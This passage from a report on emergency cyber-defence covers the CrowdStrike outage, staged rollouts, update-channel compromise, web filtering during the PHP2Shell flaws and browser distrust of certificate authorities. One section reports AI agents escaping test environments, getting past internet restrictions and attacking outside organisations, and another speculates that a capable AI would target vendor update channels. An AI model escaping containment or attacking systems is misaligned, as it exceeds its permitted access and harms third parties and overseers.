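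CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch in a detection feature it had added in February. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Testers missed this because their test files used a wildcard, which matches anything, for the last input, so the sensor never needed to read it. The first four content files for the feature, in March and April, also used a wildcard there and caused no trouble. On 19 July the company sent one that required a specific value for input 21. The checking program passed the file because the program was also written for 21 inputs. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed.

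CrowdStrike sent out the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). The file reached Windows computers that were online during that time and running a recent enough version of the company's sensor. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that run critical services.

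Withdrawing the file did not repair machines that had already crashed. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download the corrected file. CrowdStrike advised customers to restart them on a wired network, which connects sooner than wifi, to give the download a better chance of finishing before the next crash. If that failed, someone had to delete the faulty file from the machine, in some cases with a USB drive made for the purpose. Encrypted disks could also require a recovery key. For a server in the cloud, an engineer could detach its disk, attach it to a working server, delete the file there and move the disk back. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help customers.

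CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July. Compared with the week before the failure, more than 97% of its Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week. These percentages cover all Windows sensors, including the many that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines that had recovered by 24 July may have been well below 97%. Clearing up the mistake took about ten days, although it had spread in 78 minutes. A sensor that could not crash in this way became generally available on 9 August.

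### Speed against staged testing

Dumitraș (2015) described the underlying problem as a conflict between security, which calls for fast updates, and reliability, which calls for care not to break other software. The fault in CrowdStrike's update would have been easy to catch, because machines crashed soon after receiving the file. If the company had sent it to 1% of machines first and taken the same 78 minutes to notice, about 85,000 machines would have failed, and everyone else would have waited a little over an hour. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing content files in stages and given customers more control over when they arrive.

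The cost of waiting depends on how busy attackers are. Suppose an update goes to 1% of machines at once, to 10% after a day and to the rest after two days. Compared with an immediate release to everyone, each machine spends an average of 0.99 + 0.90 = 1.89 extra days unprotected. Let a be the share of unprotected machines that attackers break into each day, and q the chance that an update would crash every machine that received it. If the first ring always reveals such a fault, staging adds about 1.89a break-ins per machine and prevents 0.99q crashes. If a break-in and a crash do equal damage, staging is worthwhile as long as

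a < 0.52q

If one update in 1,000 is this bad, the threshold is about one break-in per 1,900 unprotected machines per day. If a break-in does ten times as much damage as a crash, the threshold falls to one per 19,000. Most flaws are far below both figures because nobody attacks them. A flaw that AI agents are already exploiting across the internet could be far above them.

A vendor can often release an update in stages and still finish in time, even when attackers move quickly. In the PaperCut campaign, the first known break-in came on 31 August 2026, four days after the vendor's advisory, so a two-day staged rollout that started with the advisory would have finished in time. When attackers are already using a flaw before the patch exists, the vendor has a reason to cut each stage to an hour or two. Stages that short still catch immediate crashes, but they miss faults that appear only after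 days of use and leave less time to check that the fix works. Lbath and colleagues cite research in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability fully, and each failure requires another update.

### When attackers control the channel

An attacker who controlled a vendor's update channel could run new code on every machine it reaches, as quickly as CrowdStrike's faulty file spread. The vendor could withdraw the malicious update within an hour, but by then the attacker might have installed other software that would remain. A very capable AI system would have good reason to attack a few large vendors rather than millions of separate machines.

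The best-known case of tampered vendor updates is SolarWinds, a US maker of network-management software. In 2020, intruders whom the US government linked to Russian foreign intelligence used the company's own build systems to put a backdoor in its Orion product. Customers began downloading the altered updates that spring, and the operation did not become public until December. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed them, and US officials later said the intruders had gone on to compromise about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. Customers generally installed Orion updates themselves, so remote installation by the vendor could have spread the backdoor faster. In 2023, attackers also tampered with the desktop program of 3CX. 3CX said that more than 600,000 companies used its office phone products, but only some of them ran the affected versions.

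Signing stops an outsider from sending a fake update or altering a real one on the way. It did not stop the SolarWinds intruders, because they added their code before the company signed the files. Reproducible builds address that problem. Two separate teams build the same source code on separate systems and check that the results match exactly, so an intruder would have to tamper with both systems in the same way to escape notice. The method offers no protection if the source code is already malicious.

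Staged release helps when malicious code causes noticeable problems early. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer investigated slightly slow logins on a test system and discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. By then the altered version had reached mainly test and fast-moving editions of Linux rather than stable ones. The SolarWinds backdoor, however, stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, so a first stage lasting two days would have shown nothing unusual.

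Independent approval means that no person or system can release an update until a second team inside the company, or an outside body, agrees. Its value depends on what the reviewers examine. Microsoft certifies each new version of CrowdStrike's sensor together with the content files that exist at the time, so the certification of February's sensor could not cover a file written in July. After the failure, CrowdStrike hired two outside firms to review its code and release process. For urgent updates, reviewers would have to be on call at any hour and would need the authority to refuse.

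These measures make a compromised channel less likely and easier to notice, but they delay each update by hours or days. Switching the channels off would be a poor alternative, because attackers can target a vendor's channel whether or not defenders use it in an emergency, and machines that don't receive the updates stay open to flaws that are already public. The stronger version of the objection is that if a crisis leads vendors to skip the second build or the second approval, an attacker could cause the crisis in order to get a malicious update through.

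### Which windows a push can meet

Remote updates from the vendor are one of the few measures that can work within a three-week window, provided that a fix exists, which depends on how fast programmers or AI can write one. A staged release can reach connected machines with automatic updates on in two days, so coverage depends on how many machines meet those conditions when the window opens. Vendors and administrators can raise that number beforehand by turning on automatic installation by default and keeping devices on a version that receives urgent fixes. A vendor that sends fixes only to its newest version could also prepare to send them to the previous one, which would have covered another 14% of iPhones in June 2026.

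Within six months, administrators can move lagging machines off slow release channels, and phone makers can shorten the time between a public fix and a finished update. At the Pixel's median of 181 days, that process would take the full six months. Three years is long enough to bring hand-updated servers into automatic channels and to replace some devices that no longer receive updates.

A vendor that wants to push an update within hours needs to already have staged rollout rings, an automatic stop, a second approver, and a way for machines to return to the last working version when an update stops them from starting. Owners need a copy of their disk recovery keys that they can reach when every Windows computer in the building is down.

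## Cloud-side controls and configuration changes

Some defences need no new code on the defended machine. A company that runs an online service can change it on its own computers for every customer at once. A company that filters web traffic can add a rule that blocks known attacks before they reach an unpatched system. Owners can also change settings by closing a port (a numbered channel through which a computer accepts connections), cancelling passwords and access keys, requiring a second proof of identity at login, or disconnecting the system.

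| Measure | Who acts | Time to act once someone decides | How to reverse it | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to an online service | The provider | Minutes to days | Restore the earlier version | Customers' programs that relied on the old behaviour |
| Shielding rule | The filtering company, and sometimes the customer | Hours to write, then seconds or minutes to spread | Switch the rule off | Honest requests that resemble an attack |
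| Closed port | The owner | Minutes per system | Reopen it | Anything that connects through the port |
| Cancelled credentials | The owner | Minutes to cancel, longer to replace | Issue new ones | Programs that log in with the old ones |
| Stronger login | The owner and every user | Minutes to require, often weeks to enrol everyone | Drop the requirement | Access for people and old programs that cannot comply |
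| Disconnection | The owner | Minutes to hours | Reconnect after checks | The whole service |

A web hosting company, for example, can update the software it manages behind all its customers' websites, and the customers need only check that it has done so.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites whose language is known. In early August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif, partly using OpenAI's tools, found two flaws in PHP that could let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in. The flaws, later nicknamed PHP2Shell, affected every version from the past decade. PHP's developers kept them secret while preparing a patch, but news leaked on 20 October. Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake. The developers moved the release forward a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October, according to the timeline in *PHP2Shell*,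 an analysis by the web-traffic filtering company Fastly.

Cloudflare, a larger filtering company, had rules against the PHP flaws in place for free and paying customers about nine hours before the patch, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. It could do this because it had worked with the PHP Foundation, OpenAI and the security firm Wiz before the disclosure, according to DonanımHaber's *Cloudflare, PHP açıklarına karşı koruma sağladı*.

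Cloudflare was nine hours early by the public timeline, but attackers had started sooner. Moses, who writes for Amazon's security blog, reports that one of the company's decoy systems recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patch. Cloudflare's rules arrived more than three days after that first known attempt and about eleven weeks after Calif discovered the flaws. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of them. It was also unclear whether the early attempts would have worked on real systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

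Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by the next day. It had more time four years earlier, in June 2022, when a flaw became public in Confluence, a program for sharing documents within companies. Cloudflare had rules in place worldwide in under four hours and saw the first confirmed attack more than ten hours after that.

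### Who a filter protects

A shielding rule protects only the traffic that passes through the filter. Cloudflare says that about a fifth of the world's websites use its services. Its competitors cover more sites, but some customers never turn their filters on. Cloudflare applied its PHP rules automatically but advised paying customers to check that the rules were set to block. Fastly's customers had to opt in.

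Attackers can also bypass a filter. The most common attack tool that Fastly saw contacted servers by numerical address rather than by website name. Such a request can reach a server that accepts connections from anyone, even when its website normally sits behind a filter. To prevent this, the owner has to set the server to accept web traffic only from the filtering company.

Some flaws are hard to filter. Many attacks contain text that a rule can detect, but Fastly found no such text in the PHP attacks, which work by making a request fail at exactly the wrong moment. When researchers disclosed a later batch of flaws in React and Next.js, two popular tools for building websites, Cloudflare's *Changelog* warned that the company's filter could not block several of them. Cloudflare had received little notice, and for others it was still checking whether a rule would break customers' sites. On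 18 November 2026 it released six new rules against the Java4Shell flaw, but they only recorded suspicious requests, because blocking them might also have stopped legitimate ones (Releasebot, *Application Security Updates & Release Notes*, 2026).

IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* describes attackers altering their requests to get past Cloudflare's defences, and Cloudflare's engineers updating the rules in response. Fastly watched one scanning tool go from version 4.0 to 7.2 in about eleven hours. It is unknown how often the attackers succeeded, because the filtering companies count attempts and, according to Fastly, a successful attack on PHP can look the same as a failed one from outside the server. Attempts are also hard to count. Defenders were sharing two patterns as signs of PHP attacks, but in the hour that Fastly checked,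 98.6% and 99.9% of the traffic matching them was attacks on React.

In the coverage formula, an automatic shielding rule has a half-life close to zero but a low M. Patching after the PHP release had the opposite weakness. The scanning company Censys found 11.2 million PHP services on a fixed version nearly a week later and 32.5 million on a vulnerable one, so about a quarter of those that reported a version had the fix, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Owners updated roughly 4.3 million services a day on 22 and 23 October, and then the pace fell sharply. (The true share may be higher, because some Linux suppliers fix PHP without changing its version number, and more than 60 million other services reported no version.)

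If a quarter of servers have the patch, a fifth sit behind a filter, and the two are independent, then together they protect 1 − 0.75 × 0.80, or 40%, of servers. If the filter stops only half of the attacks, the figure falls to about a third. A filter gives owners more time to patch the servers behind it, but most of the others remain vulnerable until their owners patch them.

### The React outage of December 2025

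The React attacks that confused the PHP counts exploited a flaw disclosed on 3 December 2025. It let outsiders run code on servers that used React Server Components, a feature for building pages on the server. Cloudflare had put a blocking rule in place the day before the disclosure (*WAF Release*, 2025). Amazon saw attacks within hours, and Cloudflare counted more than a billion attempts in the first 11 days.

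Two days after the disclosure, Cloudflare broke part of its own network while trying to improve this protection. Its filter was reading only the first 128 kilobytes of each request, so engineers began rolling out a 1-megabyte limit in stages to match what many React sites accept. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, and customers didn't depend on it, so the engineers turned it off through a separate system that sends settings to every server within seconds, without stages.

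Turning off the tool triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years in an older version of Cloudflare's software. Websites that used both that version and Cloudflare's standard rules returned errors instead of pages. Cloudflare (2025) reported that these sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic it handled. The change went out at 08:47 UTC, staff declared an incident at 08:50 after automatic alerts, and engineers had restored service to all sites by 09:12.

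A small supporting change caused the outage, not the blocking rule or the larger reading limit. The change seemed harmless, so it skipped the staged release. A similar outage had followed another security change on 18 November. Cloudflare had already promised to release such settings in stages but had not finished the work.

Recovery was far quicker than after CrowdStrike's faulty file, because Cloudflare's error affected its own servers and broke nothing on customers' machines. Cloudflare then locked down changes to its network until it had better ways to undo them. A provider that did this during a crisis would have to choose between adding urgent rules and keeping its network stable.

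### What AI developers can switch off

Lbath and colleagues point out that the most capable AI models often run only on their developers' computers, and that customers reach them through interfaces the developers control. A developer can therefore withdraw a model, limit who may use it, or cut its access to tools, such as the ability to run code or browse the web. The developer makes these changes on its own systems, so in principle they can take effect about as fast as Cloudflare's settings did. They would also interrupt customers who depend on the model, including defenders. OpenAI's tools, for example, helped find the PHP flaws.

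In 2026, AI companies took much longer to notice problems than to switch systems off. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke out of their environment and attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI's technical report dates the Hugging Face attack to 11–13 July, but the company did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. It then moved to contain them. In August it announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models. After an agent got past internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped the affected training run and by 25 September had announced a wider pause covering most tool use by its most capable models. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. In a post on 31 August, it described halting outside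 hacking tests and pausing some riskier training for several weeks.

Most of these pauses affected training and testing, which don't involve customers. Withdrawing a popular product would probably meet more resistance. Anthropic avoided that problem with Claude Mythos Preview because the model's release was restricted and it had no general users.

Developers also cannot shut off open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Withdrawing access therefore works best before open-weight models catch up, or when the danger comes from a model that still runs only on its developer's machines.

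### Settings and disconnection

Site owners who could not update PHP at once could reduce their risk by changing one setting. On 21 October the PHP Foundation advised them to switch off a feature that tracks the progress of file uploads. Two days later it announced a third, still unpatched flaw in the same feature. Anyone who had already switched it off was safe from that flaw too, according to Cybernews' *PHP’s nightmare is far from over*, but Cloudflare's rule against the flaw covered only sites that used the feature's default field name.

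Other settings carried more risk. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* lists several that reduce the danger without removing it, including one that lifts PHP's limit on memory per request, which would make a server easier to overload. Owners also had to restart every PHP process before a new setting or a patch took effect.

Many governments disconnected their sites. The Czech government took its website offline at 17:00 GMT on 21 October, three hours after the patch came out. Finland's state IT centre shut down the government's public web services the same day, and the Port of Rotterdam and numerous Dutch hospitals took their websites down, according to The National's *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* (2026). By the next day, 32 British government services were unavailable and four were partly unavailable, mostly as a precaution.

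Britain had more warning than most. OpenAI had briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) the week before, according to LBC's *Thirty-two Government services offline amid PHP cybersecurity issue*, and the government had told its agencies to identify affected systems and prepare. Many services still went offline, which suggests that a few days' notice was not enough to get every system ready, though some agencies may have judged that a short closure would do little harm.

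Reconnecting took longer than disconnecting. Latvia had restored almost all its public-sector websites by 26 October, five days after the patch, but some offered only basic functions. Each site's operator decided separately when to let in visitors from abroad, according to Jauns.lv's *Atklāta jauna un ļoti specifiskos apstākļos izmantojama PHP ievainojamība, brīdina "Cert.lv"*. The closures were tolerable partly because most of the sites provided information or paperwork. Downing Street said they affected no large critical service used by the public. Disconnecting a hospital's patient records or an electricity control room would do much more harm, and a government would need legal power to order a private owner to do it.

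It is hard to tell how many break-ins the closures prevented. The attack proved difficult to carry out reliably, and several security companies initially found no confirmed victims even though millions of servers remained unpatched. The security company Dream later reported 25 compromised servers in a campaign that began on 23 October, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026). The attackers targeted Palo Alto Networks firewalls, which use PHP internally, and combined the PHP flaws with a Linux flaw to take full control in under 15 minutes. In the break-in Dream described in detail, they entered through a management page that the company said "should never have been exposed to the internet". The owner could have closed off that page in minutes at any time before the attack.

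### Why a quick order takes days to finish

The NCSC recommends that organisations finish routine updates to internet-facing services within five days. When attackers are already using a flaw, it expects some fixes in under 72, 48 or 24 hours. Katie Barnett, of the consultancy Toro Solutions, describes this guidance and asks whether organisations could meet it.

The PaperCut and PHP campaigns show how strict the shorter limits need to be. An organisation that used the full five days would have patched PaperCut on 1 September, the day of the main wave of attacks. For PHP, five days ended on 26 October, three days after the start of the campaign that Dream traced. A 72-hour limit would have been short enough to stop the PaperCut attacker but not the PHP one, while a 24-hour limit would have stopped both. No patching deadline could have stopped an attack on 17 October, when the only people who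 knew of the flaw had been told in confidence or had learned of it from a leak.

Changing a setting or cutting a connection takes minutes, so most of the time goes on finding out what to change and who may change it. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* reports that CISA told organisations to start by listing every system that runs PHP, which is often a hidden part of other software. Hacktron adds that a server can contain two copies of PHP, so an administrator who checks the version from the command line may not be checking the copy that serves web pages. Outside scans can fill some of the gaps, though they mostly find systems that answer from the open internet. Latvia's cybersecurity agency found about 6,000 potentially vulnerable systems in the country and alerted the private companies that provide important services.

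Owners also hesitate because they don't know what else depends on a system. Closing a port or cancelling an access key might stop a payroll program that someone set up years ago and never documented. Barnett notes that taking a system offline can cause a bigger problem than leaving it running.

Responsibility is also often split. A contractor may update the operating systems while other suppliers look after the network equipment and specialist programs, with no agreement on who acts in an emergency. Suppose an organisation needs four days to find every copy of PHP, one day to get its contractor's approval and ten minutes to make the change. Automating the change would save ten minutes, while an up-to-date inventory could save most of the four days.

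An inventory is useful in an emergency only if it lists the software in each system, whether the system is reachable from the internet, what depends on it, and who may switch it off. Someone has to keep it current as people add systems. Contracts also need attention in advance, because if a contractor has agreed to make changes only on scheduled dates, the owner may know which server to disconnect and still have to wait.

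## Certificate authority trust enforced by browsers

Owners decide when to patch most systems and change most settings, and many act late. But browsers check the identity of websites, so browser makers can set a date after which a website that has not changed stops working normally for most of its visitors.

### Certificates, authorities and root stores

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser needs evidence that the server belongs to the bank and not to someone intercepting the connection. The server sends a certificate that links the site's name to a public cryptographic key, then proves that it holds the matching private key. A certificate authority (CA) signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the name.

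Browsers and operating systems each use a root store, a list of the authorities they trust. An authority usually keeps its root key offline and uses it to approve intermediate keys, which sign the websites' certificates. The browser follows this chain from the site's certificate back to a root on its list. If this check fails, the visitor sees a full-page warning.

Any authority on a browser's trusted list can sign a certificate for any website. A bank that chooses its own authority carefully is still exposed if another authority loses control of its keys.

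Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, run the most important root stores. Google's root store covers Chrome on computers and Android phones, but Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) explains that Apple's policies prevent Chrome from using it on iPhones. Few organisations can accept a website that triggers a warning in Chrome or on every iPhone, so when one of these companies stops trusting an authority, website owners have to replace their certificates, even though they have no contract with the browser maker and no law requires it.

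### How Chrome stopped trusting Entrust

Google decided in 2024 to drop Entrust, which had been a publicly trusted authority for more than two decades. Authorities that break the industry's common rules have to publish incident reports, which browser makers and outside researchers then question in public. Dickson (2024), in *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, lists rule violations, some of them wilful, late or incomplete reports, and more than six years of broken promises. Entrust wrote an improvement plan and then revised it, but Google found neither version convincing.

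Entrust's chief executive gave a milder account in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (Wilkinson, 2024). He said the company misread the rules, issued faulty certificates as a result, and then gave customers more than the permitted five days to replace them. He accepted that keeping earlier promises could have helped prevent the problem.

Nobody had stolen Entrust's keys, so Google could give website owners time to switch certificate authorities. On 27 June 2024 it announced that Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after 31 October. In September it postponed the cut-off to 11 November, to match the release of Chrome 131.

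Chrome dates certificates using timestamps from Certificate Transparency logs, which are public records of issued certificates, because an authority could backdate the issue date it writes in a certificate. Browser makers caught the Chinese authority WoSign doing so in 2016. Under the method Google used for Entrust, a certificate works until it expires if the earliest log timestamp attached to it is on or before the cut-off. If that timestamp is later, the visitor sees a warning. Google deletes the root from its list once no valid certificates from before the cut-off remain, according to its *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026).

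Website owners could test the effect in advance by starting Chrome with a special option. Companies that used Entrust certificates on their internal networks could override the block by installing the root on their own computers.

Apple set its cut-off at 15 November and Mozilla at 30 November. After Wilson (2024) posted *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* on 31 July, one participant in the discussion asked why the dates did not match. He pointed out that an owner who tested a site in one browser might wrongly conclude that it worked in all of them.

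The cut-off could take up to 535 days from Google's announcement to have its full effect. Google gave 137 days' notice, and an owner could obtain a certificate as late as 11 November 2024 and use it for the maximum of 398 days, until 14 December 2025. With a maximum lifetime of 47 days, the longest wait would have been 184 days.

In *Distrust of Entrust by Google*, a thread on the forum of Let's Encrypt, a large free authority, one participant asked why Google had given months of notice instead of acting at once. Others supposed that it had weighed security against the time customers needed to move. Customers had plenty of other authorities to choose from, and Entrust arranged to keep supplying them with certificates issued by another authority, SSL.com. *Google Chrome to Distrust Two Certificate Authorities Over Compliance and Conduct Issues* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that Entrust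 later sold its certificate business to Sectigo. Google used the same method in 2025 against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, with about two months' notice.

Chrome kept accepting new Entrust certificates during the notice period. Continuing to accept them is tolerable when an authority has been careless, but not when an attacker has its key.

### Why some removals take hours and others take months

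In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 fraudulent certificates. Someone used one of these certificates to intercept Google traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July but did not warn the browser makers. The browser makers found out after an Iranian user posted about a Chrome warning on 28 August, and they began blocking DigiNotar within about two days.

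Some Dutch government sites depended on DigiNotar, which slightly slowed its removal even during an active attack. Mozilla at first exempted the government's certificates, then dropped the exemption a few days later when it became clear they were also unsafe. Microsoft delayed its final update in the Netherlands for a week at the Dutch government's request.

Symantec was a much larger authority, and it and its brands had issued more than 30% of the certificates valid in January 2015. Google published its first plan to withdraw trust in March 2017, after researchers found certificates that Symantec and its partners had issued improperly. Chrome began rejecting the older certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October 2018, about 19 months after the first plan. DigiCert, another authority, bought the business and replaced customers' certificates. Mozilla still postponed its last step in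 withdrawing trust by several weeks because more than 1% of the million most popular websites had not switched.

Browser makers can block an authority's keys within days when doing so inconveniences almost nobody, as they did in October 2026. The Indian authority eMudhra had created eight intermediate keys that should have been random numbers more than 100 digits long, but each was smaller than 256. Anyone could recover them from the public certificates in under a second, according to Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026). A researcher reported this to the browser makers on the evening of 17 October. Mozilla's block reached Firefox in under three hours, without users having to update or restart, as The Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates* describes. Google blocked the keys in Chrome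 the same day. Apple did so on 19 October, and Microsoft on 20 October.

Browser makers could block the eight intermediates, the most dangerous part of the problem, at once. This broke no websites because the intermediates had issued no certificates to customers. Removing the root above them was harder because owners would have to replace about 30,000 certificates, by eMudhra's estimate. Google scheduled that removal for 27 October, ten days after the report, which gave legitimate sites a little time.

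The keys had existed for more than 17 months before anyone reported them, so most of the exposure came before the response began. Punto Informatico's *Otto certificati TLS compromessi* notes that two independent audits had missed the fault. Google found no website certificates from the six affected website issuers in the public logs. Because Chrome rejects unlogged certificates, this is good evidence that nobody had used the keys against Chrome users. It is weaker evidence for other software, much of which does not check the logs.

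In December 2026 browser makers faced a threat to far more websites. AI companies had told the US National Security Agency (NSA) about discoveries that weakened some cryptographic systems in use. On 2 December the agency called for a faster move to quantum-resistant methods, but it did not name the weakened systems. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* then announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificate authority keys that use P-256, a common type of elliptic-curve key. Chrome will reject every certificate that depends on such a key, even if it was issued before that date.

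There is little evidence that P-256 is broken. In CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi says nothing in the browser makers' actions suggests they believe a practical break exists today. US agencies said in a joint statement that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. Google still acted on the possibility of a break, giving a little over three months' notice.

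About 25% of the valid certificates that Chrome trusts depend on an affected key, according to El Destape's *El cambio de seguridad de Chrome que podría mostrar alertas*, but more than 99% of them will expire before the deadline. If the authorities switch keys in time, site owners whose servers renew certificates automatically may not need to do anything. Google Trust Services, one of the largest affected issuers, had switched its default to other keys by 3 December and aimed to stop issuing from the affected chains by the end of the following week, according to Infobae's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026).

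Symantec's certificates and those that depend on P-256 each made up roughly a quarter to a third of the web's certificates, but browser makers allowed 19 months for Symantec's and 102 days for those that depend on P-256. Shorter certificate lifetimes explain only part of the difference. In 2017 a certificate could last up to 39 months, so waiting for Symantec's to expire would have taken until at least mid-2020. Symantec's customers also had to move to a different issuer, whereas most authorities with P-256 keys can sign with another key. The suspected threat in the P-256 case is also more urgent.

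### Shorter lifetimes as groundwork

In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree common rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a website certificate from 398 days to 47. *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records that 25 authorities voted in favour, none against and five abstained, while all four browser makers voted in favour. The cuts began in March 2026 and end in March 2029. Helme's *shorter certificates are coming* lists the steps in between.

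The ballot's proposers gave two reasons for short certificate lifetimes that matter in an emergency. Short lifetimes let websites switch quickly to new cryptographic methods when old ones fail, sometimes without warning. The proposers also argued that revocation, in which an authority cancels a certificate early, is unreliable because some software never receives notice of the cancellation, whereas browsers reliably enforce expiry dates.

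Suppose an authority switches to a safe key on day 0 after issuing certificates at a steady rate, and every owner keeps each certificate for its full lifetime of L days. The share replaced after t days is t/L, up to 100%. Patching levels off below 100% because some owners never act, but a website soon breaks if its owner never renews the certificate, so old certificates eventually disappear from use.

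| Maximum lifetime | For certificates issued from | Share replaced after 21 days | Longest wait with Entrust's 137-day notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 398 days | Before 15 March 2026 | 5% | 535 days |
| 200 days | 15 March 2026 | 11% | 337 days |
| 100 days | 15 March 2027 | 21% | 237 days |
| 47 days | 15 March 2029 | 45% | 184 days |

The model understates how quickly certificates are replaced today, because many already last only 90 days and owners often renew early. But even with 47-day certificates, at most about half would be replaced through expiry alone in a three-week window. A six-month window would be ample unless the browser maker spent most of it on notice. If the notice were as long as it was for Entrust, it would take up about three-quarters of the 184 days.

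The schedule takes almost four years from the vote to the last step. Browser makers could shorten it in an emergency, but many website owners still install certificates by hand. With a 47-day limit they would have to do so about eight times a year, so automatic renewal would be the only practical choice for most of them. Authorities have long had to revoke some certificates within 24 hours, and the ballot's proposers noted that many owners could not replace a certificate that quickly. Automatic renewal would make that deadline realistic. However, if an authority failed, a site that renewed every 47 days could go offline within weeks unless its software could switch to another issuer.

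### Concentrated power, broken sites and forgotten lists

Critics object that a handful of companies can make these decisions for the whole web. A participant in the Let's Encrypt discussion wrote that Google could block an authority almost overnight and that it held "the keys to the web". Google's policy lets it make decisions at its "sole discretion". Google also runs an authority, Google Trust Services, so it writes rules for its own competitors. Votes in the CA/Browser Forum limit this power only partly. In 2019 authorities voted down a 398-day limit on certificate lifetimes, but Apple imposed it anyway in 2020 by announcing that its browser would reject longer certificates.

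The browser makers reply that a bad authority endangers everyone, so somebody has to be able to remove it. They publish their reasons and much of the evidence, companies can override the blocks on their own machines, and the P-256 deadline applies equally to Google's own authority. These are good answers about how the makers have used their power so far, but a wrongly excluded authority still has no independent body to appeal to. An outside review before each removal would make mistakes less likely, but it would have had to finish in under three hours to avoid delaying Mozilla's block of the eMudhra keys. A review after removal would cause no delay.

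Broken sites are a more immediate worry. Most visitors can click past a certificate warning, but some sites disallow exceptions, and Chrome may then refuse to open them at all, according to UA.News' *Chrome перестанет доверять части HTTPS-сертификатов 15 марта*. Removing a root can also break legitimate sites, and The New Indian Express' *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates* (2026) reports advice to replace certificates under eMudhra's root for that reason. Google tries to limit the damage with advance notice, test tools and the log-based cut-off. The cut-off suits an authority that has been careless, but in an emergency browser makers have to accept some broken sites.

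The weakest point is software and devices outside the browsers. Phone apps, servers, payment terminals and industrial devices often carry their own copies of a root list, and some never update them. After the eMudhra report, developers had to rebuild their Go programs to get the fix. Punto Informatico warned that updates for Linux systems and small connected devices tend to arrive slowly. In The Indian Express' *‘Potentially catastrophic’* (2026), the security executive Yash Kadakia says cleaning up devices and software that owners cannot easily update could be an enormous job.

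Mozilla responded by removing the whole root from the list it maintains, because many other programs copy that list. Someone still has to install the updated list on each system that uses a copy. Browser makers can require websites to change, but they have no such power over the maker of a ten-year-old payment terminal, and some devices hold keys that no update can replace.

Old devices may also not recognise a new root. Google therefore requires an authority replacing a root to sign the new root with the old one, so that certificates from the new root work in copies of Chrome that have not received the latest list.

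### Current root policies and quantum-resistant certificates

Version 1.8 of Google's policy, from February 2026, adds several measures that prepare for faster changes. From 15 March 2027, every intermediate authority that Chrome trusts must offer automatic certificate issuance and renewal. From September 2027, each company may have at most two roots on the list, not counting those it is phasing out and temporary exceptions. Google is also removing roots whose keys are more than 15 years old, in yearly steps until 2029. For some violations, the policy sets a standard cut-off of 90 days after Google detects the problem, about a third less than the notice Entrust received.

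Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles* sets the same 15-year limit for website certificates. *Enhancing CA Practices* introduced Mozilla's 2025 policy, which promoted automatic issuance and targeted authorities that revoke certificates late. The version in force since July 2026 focuses on making authorities' operations easier to audit, according to *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026). Detailed documentation requirements follow in July 2027. Mozilla has not set a date for dropping P-256 and plans to consult the few authorities that still use weaker keys before announcing one.

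Both companies are also preparing for attackers who could forge ordinary signatures, using a quantum computer or a new mathematical method. A common type of quantum-resistant signature takes 2,420 bytes, and an ordinary certificate chain with two log timestamps needs about four signatures, or nearly 10 kilobytes. Sending that much data would slow down many connections.

Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes an alternative called Merkle Tree Certificates. An authority arranges up to millions of certificates as the leaves of a tree. It combines their hashes, which are short digital fingerprints, in pairs until a single hash, the tree head, represents them all. It signs only the tree head. To prove that its certificate is in the tree, a website sends the neighbouring hash at each level. A tree of a million certificates has about 20 levels, so with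 32-byte hashes the proof takes about 640 bytes (20 × 32). This works if the browser already has the signed tree head. Otherwise the site sends a larger version with at least two signatures, under the test rules in Clements's *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (2026). Those rules also limit the lifetime of test certificates to 7 or 47 days.

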